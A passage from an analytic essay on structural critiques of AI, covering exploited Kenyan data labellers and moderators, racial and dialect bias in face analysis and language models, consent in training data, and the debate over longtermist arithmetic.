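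A computer scientist could fairly object that some of the papers, such as those on faster algorithms, have no more reason to mention justice than a paper on geometry. But the field uses its most cited work in products, and the authors did describe its possible benefits. The sample also ends in 2019. NeurIPS required authors to write about the broader impact of their work in 2020, so the finding that 98 papers never mention harm probably doesn't apply to later papers. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), cites an analysis that found these impact statements concentrated on benefits and sometimes left out drawbacks.

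The researchers argue that even the technical values centralize power, and efficiency is their best example. An efficient method could let poorer laboratories take part, but according to the thesis, efficiency in the papers was mostly a means of building bigger systems. Suppose a new method halves the computing a task needs. A university with 10 chips can now do what used to take 20, and a company with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000. The company still has a thousand times as much computing power. Yet the university may now be able to run an experiment it could not run before, so its position hasn't become worse in every way. Whether efficiency centralizes power depends on whether success requires the biggest system or only one that is good enough.

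The study also found that the share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19. When funding is also counted, 79 per cent of the later papers had ties to companies and 81 per cent had ties to universities. According to the thesis, roughly a third of all papers at the two conferences had an author from a company in 2019, so companies are much more prominent in the influential papers than in the field as a whole. Poorer universities have become less prominent. About four-fifths of the influential papers with university authors came from the world's top fifty universities.

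These findings don't prove that companies gave researchers their values, since university scientists also value outperforming earlier work. Comparing papers with and without company money, written in the same year on the same topic, would be better evidence. The study does show that the most admired work in the field rarely stated whom it might harm, while companies were taking a larger part in the research.

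### One content filter, from order to worker

Conference papers also leave out many of the people who build AI, including the data workers who label, filter and rate the material that AI systems learn from. Gebru told TIME that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on."

When OpenAI began to plan products for the public, its model had learned from the internet and could produce the kinds of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse found there. The company decided to build a second AI system to detect such text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that workers in Kenya had helped train it. Such a detector learns to recognise harmful text from labelled examples, so people have to read thousands of passages and mark which ones contain it.

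OpenAI gave the job to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama's staff in Kenya read passages from the internet and others that OpenAI had generated by prompting its own models for horrible scenes. They had to read closely because, as Hao explained to Hendrix, they sorted each passage by whether it was violent or sexual, whether the sex was abusive, and whether the abuse involved children.

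Mophat Okinyi worked on the sexual content team, with a quota of 15,000 pieces a month. If he worked 22 eight-hour days a month, he would have had about 42 seconds to read and classify each piece. At $2 an hour, Hao's figure for such work, he would have earned a little over two cents per piece. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), a summary of Perrigo's findings, reports that the lowest-paid labellers earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax.

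OpenAI gained a chatbot to sell to schools and offices. TIME reported that when Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion, including a possible $10 billion from Microsoft. Sama earned its fee, and the filter spared the public from text they did not want to see. Okinyi got his wages, but Hao says that the work made him lose his sense of self, and that his wife then left him and took his stepdaughter with her. His family was also harmed, though they were paid nothing and had no say in the contract.

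The filter was a safety measure, and it probably prevented a good deal of harm. But a small number of people in Nairobi had to read the material it would keep from millions of users. That could be reasonable if the workers knew what they were taking on, worked short hours and received proper care. The structural question is why they could not insist on these conditions.

Hao thinks the difference in pay between a researcher and a labeller is "purely ideological" and comes from a belief that some people are superior to others. A simpler explanation is that companies compete to hire the very few people who can design a large model, while a great many people in Nairobi can read English and need a job. Labellers' pay would then be low even if everybody at OpenAI believed firmly in human equality. This explanation also fits the structural account better than Hao's, because the harm comes from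 a person's bargaining position, as it does for Young's tenant, and doesn't require anybody's contempt.

### The moderators in court

Workers who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi have taken their complaints to court. Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022, alleging that conditions were poor and that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in 2023 after Sama laid them off, and they say that the next contractor, Majorel, refused to consider hiring them. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator who had taught science to university students. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's reporting with leading to a lawsuit and a successful vote to unionise.

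Meta argued that it did no business in Kenya and had not employed the moderators directly. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases against it to proceed, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported, but refused to suspend the dismissals or order anyone to pay the moderators while they waited. Contractors are useful to a large company partly because they separate it from the workers. The ruling matters for the structural account because the judges decided that this separation does not automatically protect the company from being sued.

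Progress since then has been slow. Rulings due on 12 February 2026 were delayed, and one petitioner told allAfrica that the delay was worsening his psychological injuries. The labour court later ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica reported this as a victory for the moderators, though it settled none of their main claims. The case was back in court on 19 October 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists human trafficking, forced labour, union-busting and the deliberate infliction of mental harm among the allegations. In mid-November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) still described a dispute over who should be held responsible for the damage.

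The moderators' testimony is consistent with what Okinyi told Hao. We can't use it to estimate what proportion of data workers suffer this way, because people who sue are more likely to have been badly hurt, and many labellers do other work, such as drawing boxes around cars or checking translations. The evidence is strongest for workers who handle violent and abusive material.

### Does the work pay well by local standards?

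In its defence, Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). It also claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reported. Meta says it requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and to provide trained support. An economist might add that people accept such jobs because their other choices are worse, so a campaign that drives the companies away would hurt the people it meant to help.

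Events in 2026 give this last point some support. Sama had already stopped moderating content for Meta and was concentrating on services such as data labelling. In April it announced that Meta was ending a major contract and that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. Those workers would presumably rather have kept them.

Comparing the moderators' pay with the minimum wage leaves out the injury, and it is the wrong comparison for someone who could have taught at a university. A miner may earn more than a farm labourer and still be paid too little for the risk to his lungs, especially if nobody told him about the dust when he signed the contract. The moderators dispute that they received enough information and support. If they are right, they did not agree to the job they actually had to do, but the court has yet to decide.

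A job can leave a worker better off and still have unfair terms. Suppose 100 labellers work full-time at $2 an hour. Doubling their pay would cost about $420,000 a year, a tiny amount compared with the $10 billion that Microsoft was considering investing in OpenAI. OpenAI could have paid this without giving up the filter. It did not have to, because the labellers could neither refuse as a group nor go to a better employer. The defence therefore supports keeping the work, but gives little reason to leave its terms unchanged.

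The layoffs also show how little power the contractor has, since one client's decision ended more than a thousand jobs. Breaking up the largest technology companies might give Sama more customers to choose from, which could raise wages, but smaller and poorer customers could also demand lower prices. AI Now itself says that AI companies pursue growth and profit, as all corporations do. If so, some of the harm to data workers comes from ordinary outsourcing and would continue in a competitive market.

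### Open-weight models and falling prices

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. If such models are good and cheap, the power that comes from owning AI should spread. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day.

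AI Now replies that the most advanced systems still need enormous computing power, and that many people believe DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's. It adds that people may use so much more AI when it is cheaper that total demand for computing rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If the price of a query halves, total spending rises only if customers make more than twice as many queries. AI Now also argues that when models become cheap, the advantage passes to the companies that have the customers. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

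Spending has since risen as AI Now expected, with the 77 per cent increase planned for 2026. But high spending does not prove high demand, because companies can build too much. AI Now also claims that the cloud companies will benefit whether computing stays scarce or becomes plentiful. To be testable, this claim must allow for some outcome that would count against it, such as many customers moving from the cloud to open models on their own machines and the cloud companies' income falling. AI Now thinks this is unlikely because smaller companies are locked into the services they already use. The claim that they are locked in needs evidence, since businesses depend on electricity suppliers without being controlled by them.

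Open weights shift some power from developers to the organizations that run the models. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw it. People gain much less when others use the model on them. A landlord can download a free tenant-screening system as easily as a tenants' union can, and a tenant like Sandy still can't refuse to be screened. Releasing the weights doesn't help the data workers either, because they have already read the violent text before the model is released.

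### Public and community ownership

The East India Company's later history suggests that state ownership might not solve the problem. Britain eventually nationalised the company and India officially became a colony, but the people under British rule had no more say than before. A government that owned an AI company could similarly pay Kenyan labellers $2 an hour, and its own voters might never hear about it. Kenya's courts could find it even harder to hold a foreign state to account than to summon a director of Meta.

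Public ownership might help when the owners are also the people affected. Hao's favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in New Zealand. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy had almost destroyed, and wanted learners to be able to use them. The station let the people who had supplied the recordings decide how to use them. It asked community members whether they wanted a speech-recognition tool, built one to transcribe the recordings, and promised never to give the data to a large technology company.

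The example supports Hao's case less well for the largest systems, because a tool that transcribes one language does not need a budget of billions. A community of speakers can also agree on its purpose more easily than the users of a general chatbot could. But the example does show that some useful AI requires neither a giant company nor a government. Hao wants poorer countries to look for more of these uses instead of copying Silicon Valley.

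### Would a more diverse workforce build different systems?

Some of the best-known discoveries in AI ethics came from people the products served badly. One example is the audit of face analysis by Buolamwini and Gebru, who are both Black women. Having more researchers from outside the usual universities would probably reveal more such faults before a product went on sale.

Whether they could do anything about a fault is less certain. Managers may block them, as Google's did in Gebru's case. The study of machine-learning papers points to another obstacle. Researchers who want a career have to publish at conferences where reviewers reward performance and novelty. The thesis adds that these reviewers don't consider repairing a harmful dataset novel. A researcher from a poor background would face the same reviewers and pressure to beat performance records.

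We could test how much a team's membership matters by comparing teams with similar budgets but different members on what they build and how many faults they find. Structural critics would probably predict a clear difference in the number of faults found but a much smaller one in what gets built, since managers and investors usually decide that.

The industry's workforce is also more diverse than its research staff, if we count everyone who works on its products. It includes thousands of Africans, most of whom work for contractors. They are the lowest paid and have no part in deciding what to build. Hiring more Kenyan researchers in San Francisco would be worthwhile, but that alone would not have given Okinyi a lower quota or a counsellor.

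## Whom AI is trained on

Most of the people who contribute to an AI system never work for the company or its contractors. They post photographs or write comments that somebody collects as training data. The structural critics have three complaints about this data, which people often treat as one. The data leaves out some groups, so the product works badly for them. It also includes text that insults or stereotypes other groups. Finally, companies take people's words and pictures without asking or paying.

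A remedy for one complaint can make another worse. For instance, a company with too few pictures of Black women in its training data can solve that problem by collecting more pictures without permission.

### The missing faces

In the spring of 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The existing collections of test photographs were of little use, because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin. So they gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker skin. The programs had these error rates:

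| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall accuracy could have advertised a figure between 88 and 94 per cent. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the portraits but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the mistakes. Some African parliaments supplied worse photographs than the European ones, which might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were as sharp as Europe's. Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women there.

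The audit could not establish the cause, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the data included too few faces like those the programs got wrong. This is plausible, since the public test collections had the same gap. The companies that retrained their systems on more varied faces apparently thought so too. Because of that retraining, we can't use the error rates in the table to judge what the same companies sell now.

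Guessing a person's gender is also a different task from identifying the person, which is what the police want to do. But Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study of face recognition systems used by American police, which found that the systems were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

### When the police get an accurate system

If a police force replaced such a system with one that is equally accurate for everyone, a dark-skinned woman would be less likely to be arrested for someone else's crime. But she would also be easier to find, like the protesters in the police state.

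Suppose the force runs 1,000 searches a year on pictures of dark-skinned women. The old system identified the right woman 700 times, identified the wrong woman 50 times and returned no match 250 times. The new one identifies the right woman 950 times, identifies the wrong woman 5 times and returns no match 45 times. It makes 45 fewer false matches, which is clearly good. It also makes 250 more correct matches, but whether these are good depends on why the police were looking, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

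Even if facial recognition were equally accurate for every group, it would misidentify Black people more often if police searched their faces more often. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation of 100 American police departments that found Black people were more likely than others to be stopped and to have their faces searched. Suppose a town has equal numbers of Black and white residents, and its police search 3,000 Black faces and 1,000 white ones. If 1 per cent of searches in each group produce a false match, the police will misidentify 30 Black people and 10 white people. More training pictures can't remove that difference, because it comes from the officers' choice of whom to search.

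Structural critics take this case as proof that representation in the data is only part of the problem. The argument begins in the audit itself, where Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that people who are scarce in the data can still be frequent targets. They asked for monitoring of both the systems' accuracy and how the police used them. They added that accountability should include consent and redress, which they did not pursue in that paper. Gebru was blunter in a later interview, saying that an inaccurate system leads to wrongful arrests, but that a perfect one could still be used for surveillance or to put more people in prison.

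I can't rebut the argument for its intended claim, but it doesn't show that accuracy is a minor concern.

Making facial recognition more accurate for dark-skinned women matters to those who would otherwise be falsely matched. It could also help dark-skinned women who are victims of crime and may want the police to find their attacker. Whether improving the system is a good idea depends on what the police would otherwise do. If they would use it anyway, a more accurate version spares innocent people from false matches. But if its errors are the main reason a city council has refused to buy it, fixing them would put more people under surveillance.

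### Whose language fills the web

Language models learn from more text than anyone could read. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from 570 gigabytes of it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that even this much text does not include everybody's point of view. Google's managers had told Gebru to withdraw the paper. Its byline lists Margaret Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", while the slides for a later talk of the same name (Bender, 2022) use her real name.

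The paper traces how text gets from writers to a model and finds that some people are left out at each stage. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the text on the internet. Harassment drives some writers away, and the paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. The programs that collect web pages follow links, so they are less likely to find blogs with few links to them, such as those where older people discuss age discrimination.

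Finally, developers filter what they have collected. OpenAI selected web pages for GPT-3 by their similarity to material that included pages linked from Reddit. In 2016, 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Another large dataset excludes every page that contains any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex. The list includes "twink", slang for a young gay man, so a filter meant to protect people from degrading text removes some pages written by and for gay people along with the pornography.

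Collecting more text does not correct this imbalance. Suppose a community writes 10,000 of a million pages, or 1 per cent, and a filter removes half of its pages but only a tenth of everyone else's. The community's share falls to about 0.56 per cent. If the company collects ten times as many pages in the same way, the share is still 0.56 per cent. The model is then trained on 50,000 of the community's pages instead of 5,000, so it may become much better at processing the way these people write. But the share of the training text about the community that its own members wrote need not rise.

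Bender and colleagues also worry that a model trained on old text will keep old attitudes until somebody pays to update it, even as social movements change how people talk. Black Lives Matter, for example, changed Wikipedia's coverage of police shootings. They also ask who bears the environmental harm. Developing one translation model released an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure included an automated search for the best design, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run, but the question of fairness does not depend on it. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, and nobody was building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.

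"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. It supports this mainly with facts about who uses the internet and how companies filter the text. Inferring what people write from who they are is the weakest part of the paper, since most young men on Reddit may hold no such views. Counting how often these views appear in the data would be better evidence, but OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data.

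The paper has a name for this difficulty, "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect a dataset without describing it until it is too large to describe. Gebru had already proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like an electronic component, stating where it came from and what it is suitable for. Bender and colleagues go further and recommend collecting only as much text as the developers can afford to document. A company that followed this rule would probably have to train on far less text and accept a less capable model. The critics think that is a reasonable price, but many people who use chatbots every day would disagree. (The paper's other main argument, that language models do not understand what they produce, is a separate matter.)

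### Testing for prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) directly measured prejudice in language models against speakers of African American English. The experiment adapts a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in Standard American English and in African American English, such as one about bad dreams that ended "they be feelin too real".

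The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various next words. If "lazy" had a probability of 2 per cent after the African American English version and 1 per cent after the standard version, the model would associate laziness twice as strongly with the dialect as with standard English. In half of the experiment the two texts had the same meaning, and none of the prompts mentioned race.

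The researchers compared the results with surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any those surveys had recorded about African Americans. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favorable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

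The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7 per cent of the African American English speakers to death rather than life imprisonment, compared with 22.8 per cent of the Standard American English speakers.

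These figures measure a tendency that could affect real decisions, for example if an employer uses a model to read applicants' posts. They can't be used to estimate how many real defendants a model would harm, because courts don't sentence people on the basis of a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against unusual grammar or bad spelling could not adequately explain the results.

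Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to housing. They used 260 tweets, each in four versions: African American English, Standard American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured which adjectives ten open-weight models associated with the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten associated African American English and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English when the writer was a prospective tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer.

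This pattern suggests that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' race or nationality. The evidence is weaker for Nigeria than for America because a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. The study also measured word probabilities, not decisions about tenants. But landlords have discriminated by dialect for decades. Abdullah and Orji describe a 1999 experiment in which one man telephoned the same landlords in three dialects and got fewer appointments in mostly white areas when he did not use the standard one.

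Landlords and employers usually compare applicants with each other. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such comparison affects models' bias. Three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on qualities such as intelligence and politeness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they generally scored the version in African American English lower, though often only slightly. When they rated both together, the difference usually grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52 per cent larger, but for some other versions of Meta's LLaMA model it was smaller side by side.

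The largest differences were in how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets seemed. Part of this may be a judgement about informal writing rather than about the writer, and a person might judge it the same way. That is a weaker explanation for the lower ratings for intelligence and politeness, since the two tweets expressed the same thing.

### Do larger and better-trained models remove the bias?

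Hofmann and colleagues tested whether these faults come from immature technology by comparing models of different sizes that had the same design and training data. The larger models processed African American English better and showed less open prejudice against African Americans, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect.

They also looked at training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. GPT-3.5 had this training, but its predecessor GPT-3 did not. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives the models openly applied to African Americans improved from 0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. The adjectives they associated with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance.

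Training with feedback reduced open prejudice, so users see fewer racist answers. It apparently did not reduce prejudice against the dialect, which became harder to notice. A tester who asks GPT-3.5 about African Americans gets a reassuring answer, but an applicant may still be harmed when the model reads posts they wrote in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues write in their discussion that models trained with feedback have stronger covert prejudice. However, their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 found no significant increase, and the gap between open and covert prejudice widened because the open answers improved.

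Kondapally and colleagues report that telling models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse, at least when the models compared two tweets. This seems to contradict the finding of Hofmann and colleagues, who had asked about a racial group rather than a dialect. Both findings could be right if developers have trained models to be more careful about race than about the names of dialects.

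Sharese King, who co-wrote the 2024 study, said in the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* that there was no solution yet. But developers could presumably do more, since Hofmann and colleagues point out that the common collections of human feedback contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Kalluri said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers seemed to have ignored the problem or not known about it. A structural critic can explain this by pointing out that open racism in a chatbot embarrasses the company within hours, while a rejected applicant may never learn that a model marked her down for the way she wrote.

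Kondapally and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the bias for about half of the qualities but made it worse for several others. The results were less consistent when the model compared tweets. These findings don't show that the problem is solved or that it is permanent. Neither of the 2026 papers tested that year's leading closed models, so we can't assume they share the prejudice to the same degree.

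### Taking without asking

Even a model that treated every dialect equally would be built from other people's work. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* opens with Crawford's remark that "AI is neither artificial nor intelligent." The claim that AI is not artificial fits the view of AI as extraction, which compares collecting data with mining because in both a company takes something valuable that it did not make and keeps most of the profit. Hao makes the same charge when she compares AI companies with empires, and Gebru, in a *WIRED* essay, accused the makers of image generators of using artists' work without consent or attribution.

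A photograph's licence comes from whoever owns it, and the person pictured may never have agreed to its use. One large collection of faces that Buolamwini and Gebru describe drew a million pictures from the photo-sharing website Flickr. For their own audit, they chose members of parliament partly because their portraits were public and had permissive licences. A lack of consent hardly matters for a politician's official portrait in an academic audit, but it mattered a great deal for the homeless men in Atlanta whose faces a Google contractor collected.

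Copyright has the same limitation. Artists, authors and publishers have sued AI companies for copying their work, but copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, not the person in it. A publisher that wins or settles may also sell its archive to an AI company without paying its writers. Much of the critics' complaint could therefore remain unanswered even if the plaintiffs won every case. People could also reasonably think the copying unfair even if the courts ruled all of it legal.

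AI companies train their models on the whole web, then sell millions of customers a service that can replace some of the people who wrote it. This weakens the companies' best defence, which is that people also learn from what they read, and nobody expects a novelist to pay every author who influenced her. Individual payments, however, would be tiny. If a company paid $1 billion for ten trillion words, someone who had written a 1,000-word post would get ten cents. Like the labellers in Nairobi, writers have little to gain by bargaining one at a time. They might gain more as a group, especially if they could also decide what the company did with their work.

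Asking permission could also make the data less representative. Speakers of African American English who had read about these experiments might well refuse, and models would then handle their dialect less well. Te Hiku Media avoided this problem because the people who supplied the recordings also wanted the tool and controlled its use. People who comment on Reddit have no such arrangement with the companies that train on their comments.

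## The objection to longtermism's moral arithmetic

The moderators in Nairobi and the people whose comments trained a chatbot are alive now, but longtermists point out that most of the people our decisions could affect have not been born yet. A longtermist can think that companies treat data workers badly and still want the next charitable dollar to go to preventing extinction, based on a calculation of how many people might live in the future. Some critics object to the calculation, and others object to who performs it.

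### The argument for strong longtermism

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about ten trillion stars, and that ten billion people could live around each. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delayed settling them. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would lose almost nothing compared with never settling them. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

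Later versions depend less on space travel. The steps are roughly these:

1. A life matters equally whenever it takes place.
2. It is better for a person with a good life to exist than not to exist.
3. The number of people who might live in the future is enormous.
4. Some of what we do now changes the probability that they will live.
5. We should judge an action by its expected value.
6. So even a very small cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than most of the good we could do for people alive now.

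The first premise, as MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) put it in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, is that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. This is hard to deny, since burying poison that will kill a child is wrong even if the death comes 500 years later.

The second premise is easier to reject. Someone who is never born is not a victim with a complaint, as the poisoned child is. Some philosophers think that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. On their view, extinction would be terrible for the people who died in it, but the trillions never born would add nothing to the loss. Longtermists can partly avoid this dispute by pointing to disasters that leave people alive but harmed, such as a permanent dictatorship with an AI police force.

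Greaves and MacAskill (2021) claim in *The case for strong longtermism* that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as beginning about 100 years from now.

An obvious objection is that the effects of our actions usually fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. An action that makes such a condition less likely has effects that do not fade.

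They then compare how many lives $100 saves when spent in different ways. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Their main estimate of the number of future people is 10²⁴, which includes a small chance that we settle other planets or create conscious machines. Their "restricted" estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes neither. On the main estimate, everything they consider saves far more lives than the nets. On the restricted estimate, $100 saves fewer lives than the nets if it is spent looking for the remaining large asteroids (0.00003 lives) or preparing for pandemics (0.02 lives).

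AI is the exception. Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion, carefully spent, would lower it to 0.099 per cent. That is a reduction of 1 in 100,000, and even on the restricted estimate each $100 would save 100 lives. They say that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such figures, though they regard their own as very cautious. So for anyone who distrusts estimates that count future people in other galaxies, the case for spending more on the far future rests mainly on AI, where the evidence about costs is weakest.

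### What a very small cut in risk is worth

The best-known calculation comes from Bostrom (2013). As Thorstad (2023) reconstructs it in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, if a billion people live on Earth at any given time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call this a typical lower-end estimate. Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, lives.

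David Thorstad, a philosopher then at the same Oxford institute as Greaves and MacAskill, pointed out that this sum takes for granted that if humanity survives this century, it will also survive later ones. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) builds on a simple model by the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in every century. If we cut this century's risk by an amount *f* and leave later risks alone, the gain is *f* × *v* / *r*.

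For example, suppose that ten billion people live in each century and that each century carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it will last for ten centuries on average, counting this one. That makes 100 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. The same 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is then worth 1,000 lives, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

| Risk in every century | Expected lives if we survive this century | Value of cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
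|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 500 lives |
| 10% | 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 100,000 lives |
| 0.0001% | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

This model gives Bostrom's answer only if the risk is one in a million per century. Yet many longtermists think the risk today is very high, and Ord estimates one in six by 2100. In the table, such pessimism weakens the case for acting, because the more dangerous we think every century is, the less we gain by getting through this one. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) points out that people generally assume pessimism strengthens the case.

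Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Perhaps we are living through a "time of perils", in which we can destroy ourselves but cannot yet control what we have made, and those who survive it will be safe. If the risk is 10 per cent this century and one in a million in every later century, the cut is again worth 100 million lives. Even if the danger lasted for five centuries, about two-thirds of that value would remain. The argument is valid, but it assumes a steep and lasting fall in risk, and Thorstad does not think anyone has given a good reason to expect one. It is also unclear who would keep the risk so low for a million centuries. A world government powerful enough to do so could become the permanent dictatorship that longtermists fear.

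A more modest defence starts from our ignorance. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. A constant risk of 10 per cent per century would leave us about one chance in 38,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, which seems too gloomy for a species that has existed for more than 200,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is one in a million per century, that possibility alone makes the cut worth a million lives. This is a strong reply, but it also shows how little the final figure depends on anything we can observe. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead, the optimistic possibility adds only another 1,000 lives.

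The size of the future population is also doubtful. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. With 30 billion lives at stake, the same cut in risk is worth 300 lives. However, birth rates could recover, and the projection leaves out conscious machines.

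Thorstad accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument and disputes only their model, so his objection would matter even to someone who does not share the structural critics' views about power.

### Present injustice as a rounding error

In the 2021 *Aeon* essay *Against longtermism*, Torres called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today." Torres feared that people who put humanity's potential above everything else would become more willing to let actual people come to harm. In another essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Torres accused longtermists of turning morality into "an abstract numbers game" that trivialises the Holocaust and excuses similar atrocities in the future.

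The arithmetic supports part of this charge. An atrocity that killed ten million people would destroy a billionth of 10¹⁶ lives. Taken literally, the calculation implies that a project that cut extinction risk by two in a billion would do more good than preventing the atrocity. Nobody could measure such a small change, so almost anyone with a plan for humanity's survival could claim to have achieved it.

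Longtermists reply that Torres quotes them unfairly. One example is Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In his paper, Bostrom addresses this advice to "standard utilitarians", people who think we should always maximise total wellbeing. Most people are not utilitarians, and Bostrom does not say they have to be. But this defence is only partial, because he also says in the abstract that some mixed ethical views lead to a similar conclusion.

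Greaves and MacAskill have a better answer. Their argument compares the best use of spare money for the near future with far-future benefits that we can get "without net near-future harm". They add that saving a life with a mosquito net is a large benefit, but smaller than the alternative. On this reading, longtermism is about where to send a donation and doesn't give anyone permission to sacrifice people alive today. But a policy can do no net harm and still hurt one group, if it helps another more. To protect the first group, a longtermist needs a belief in rights that is separate from the arithmetic, as many longtermists have.

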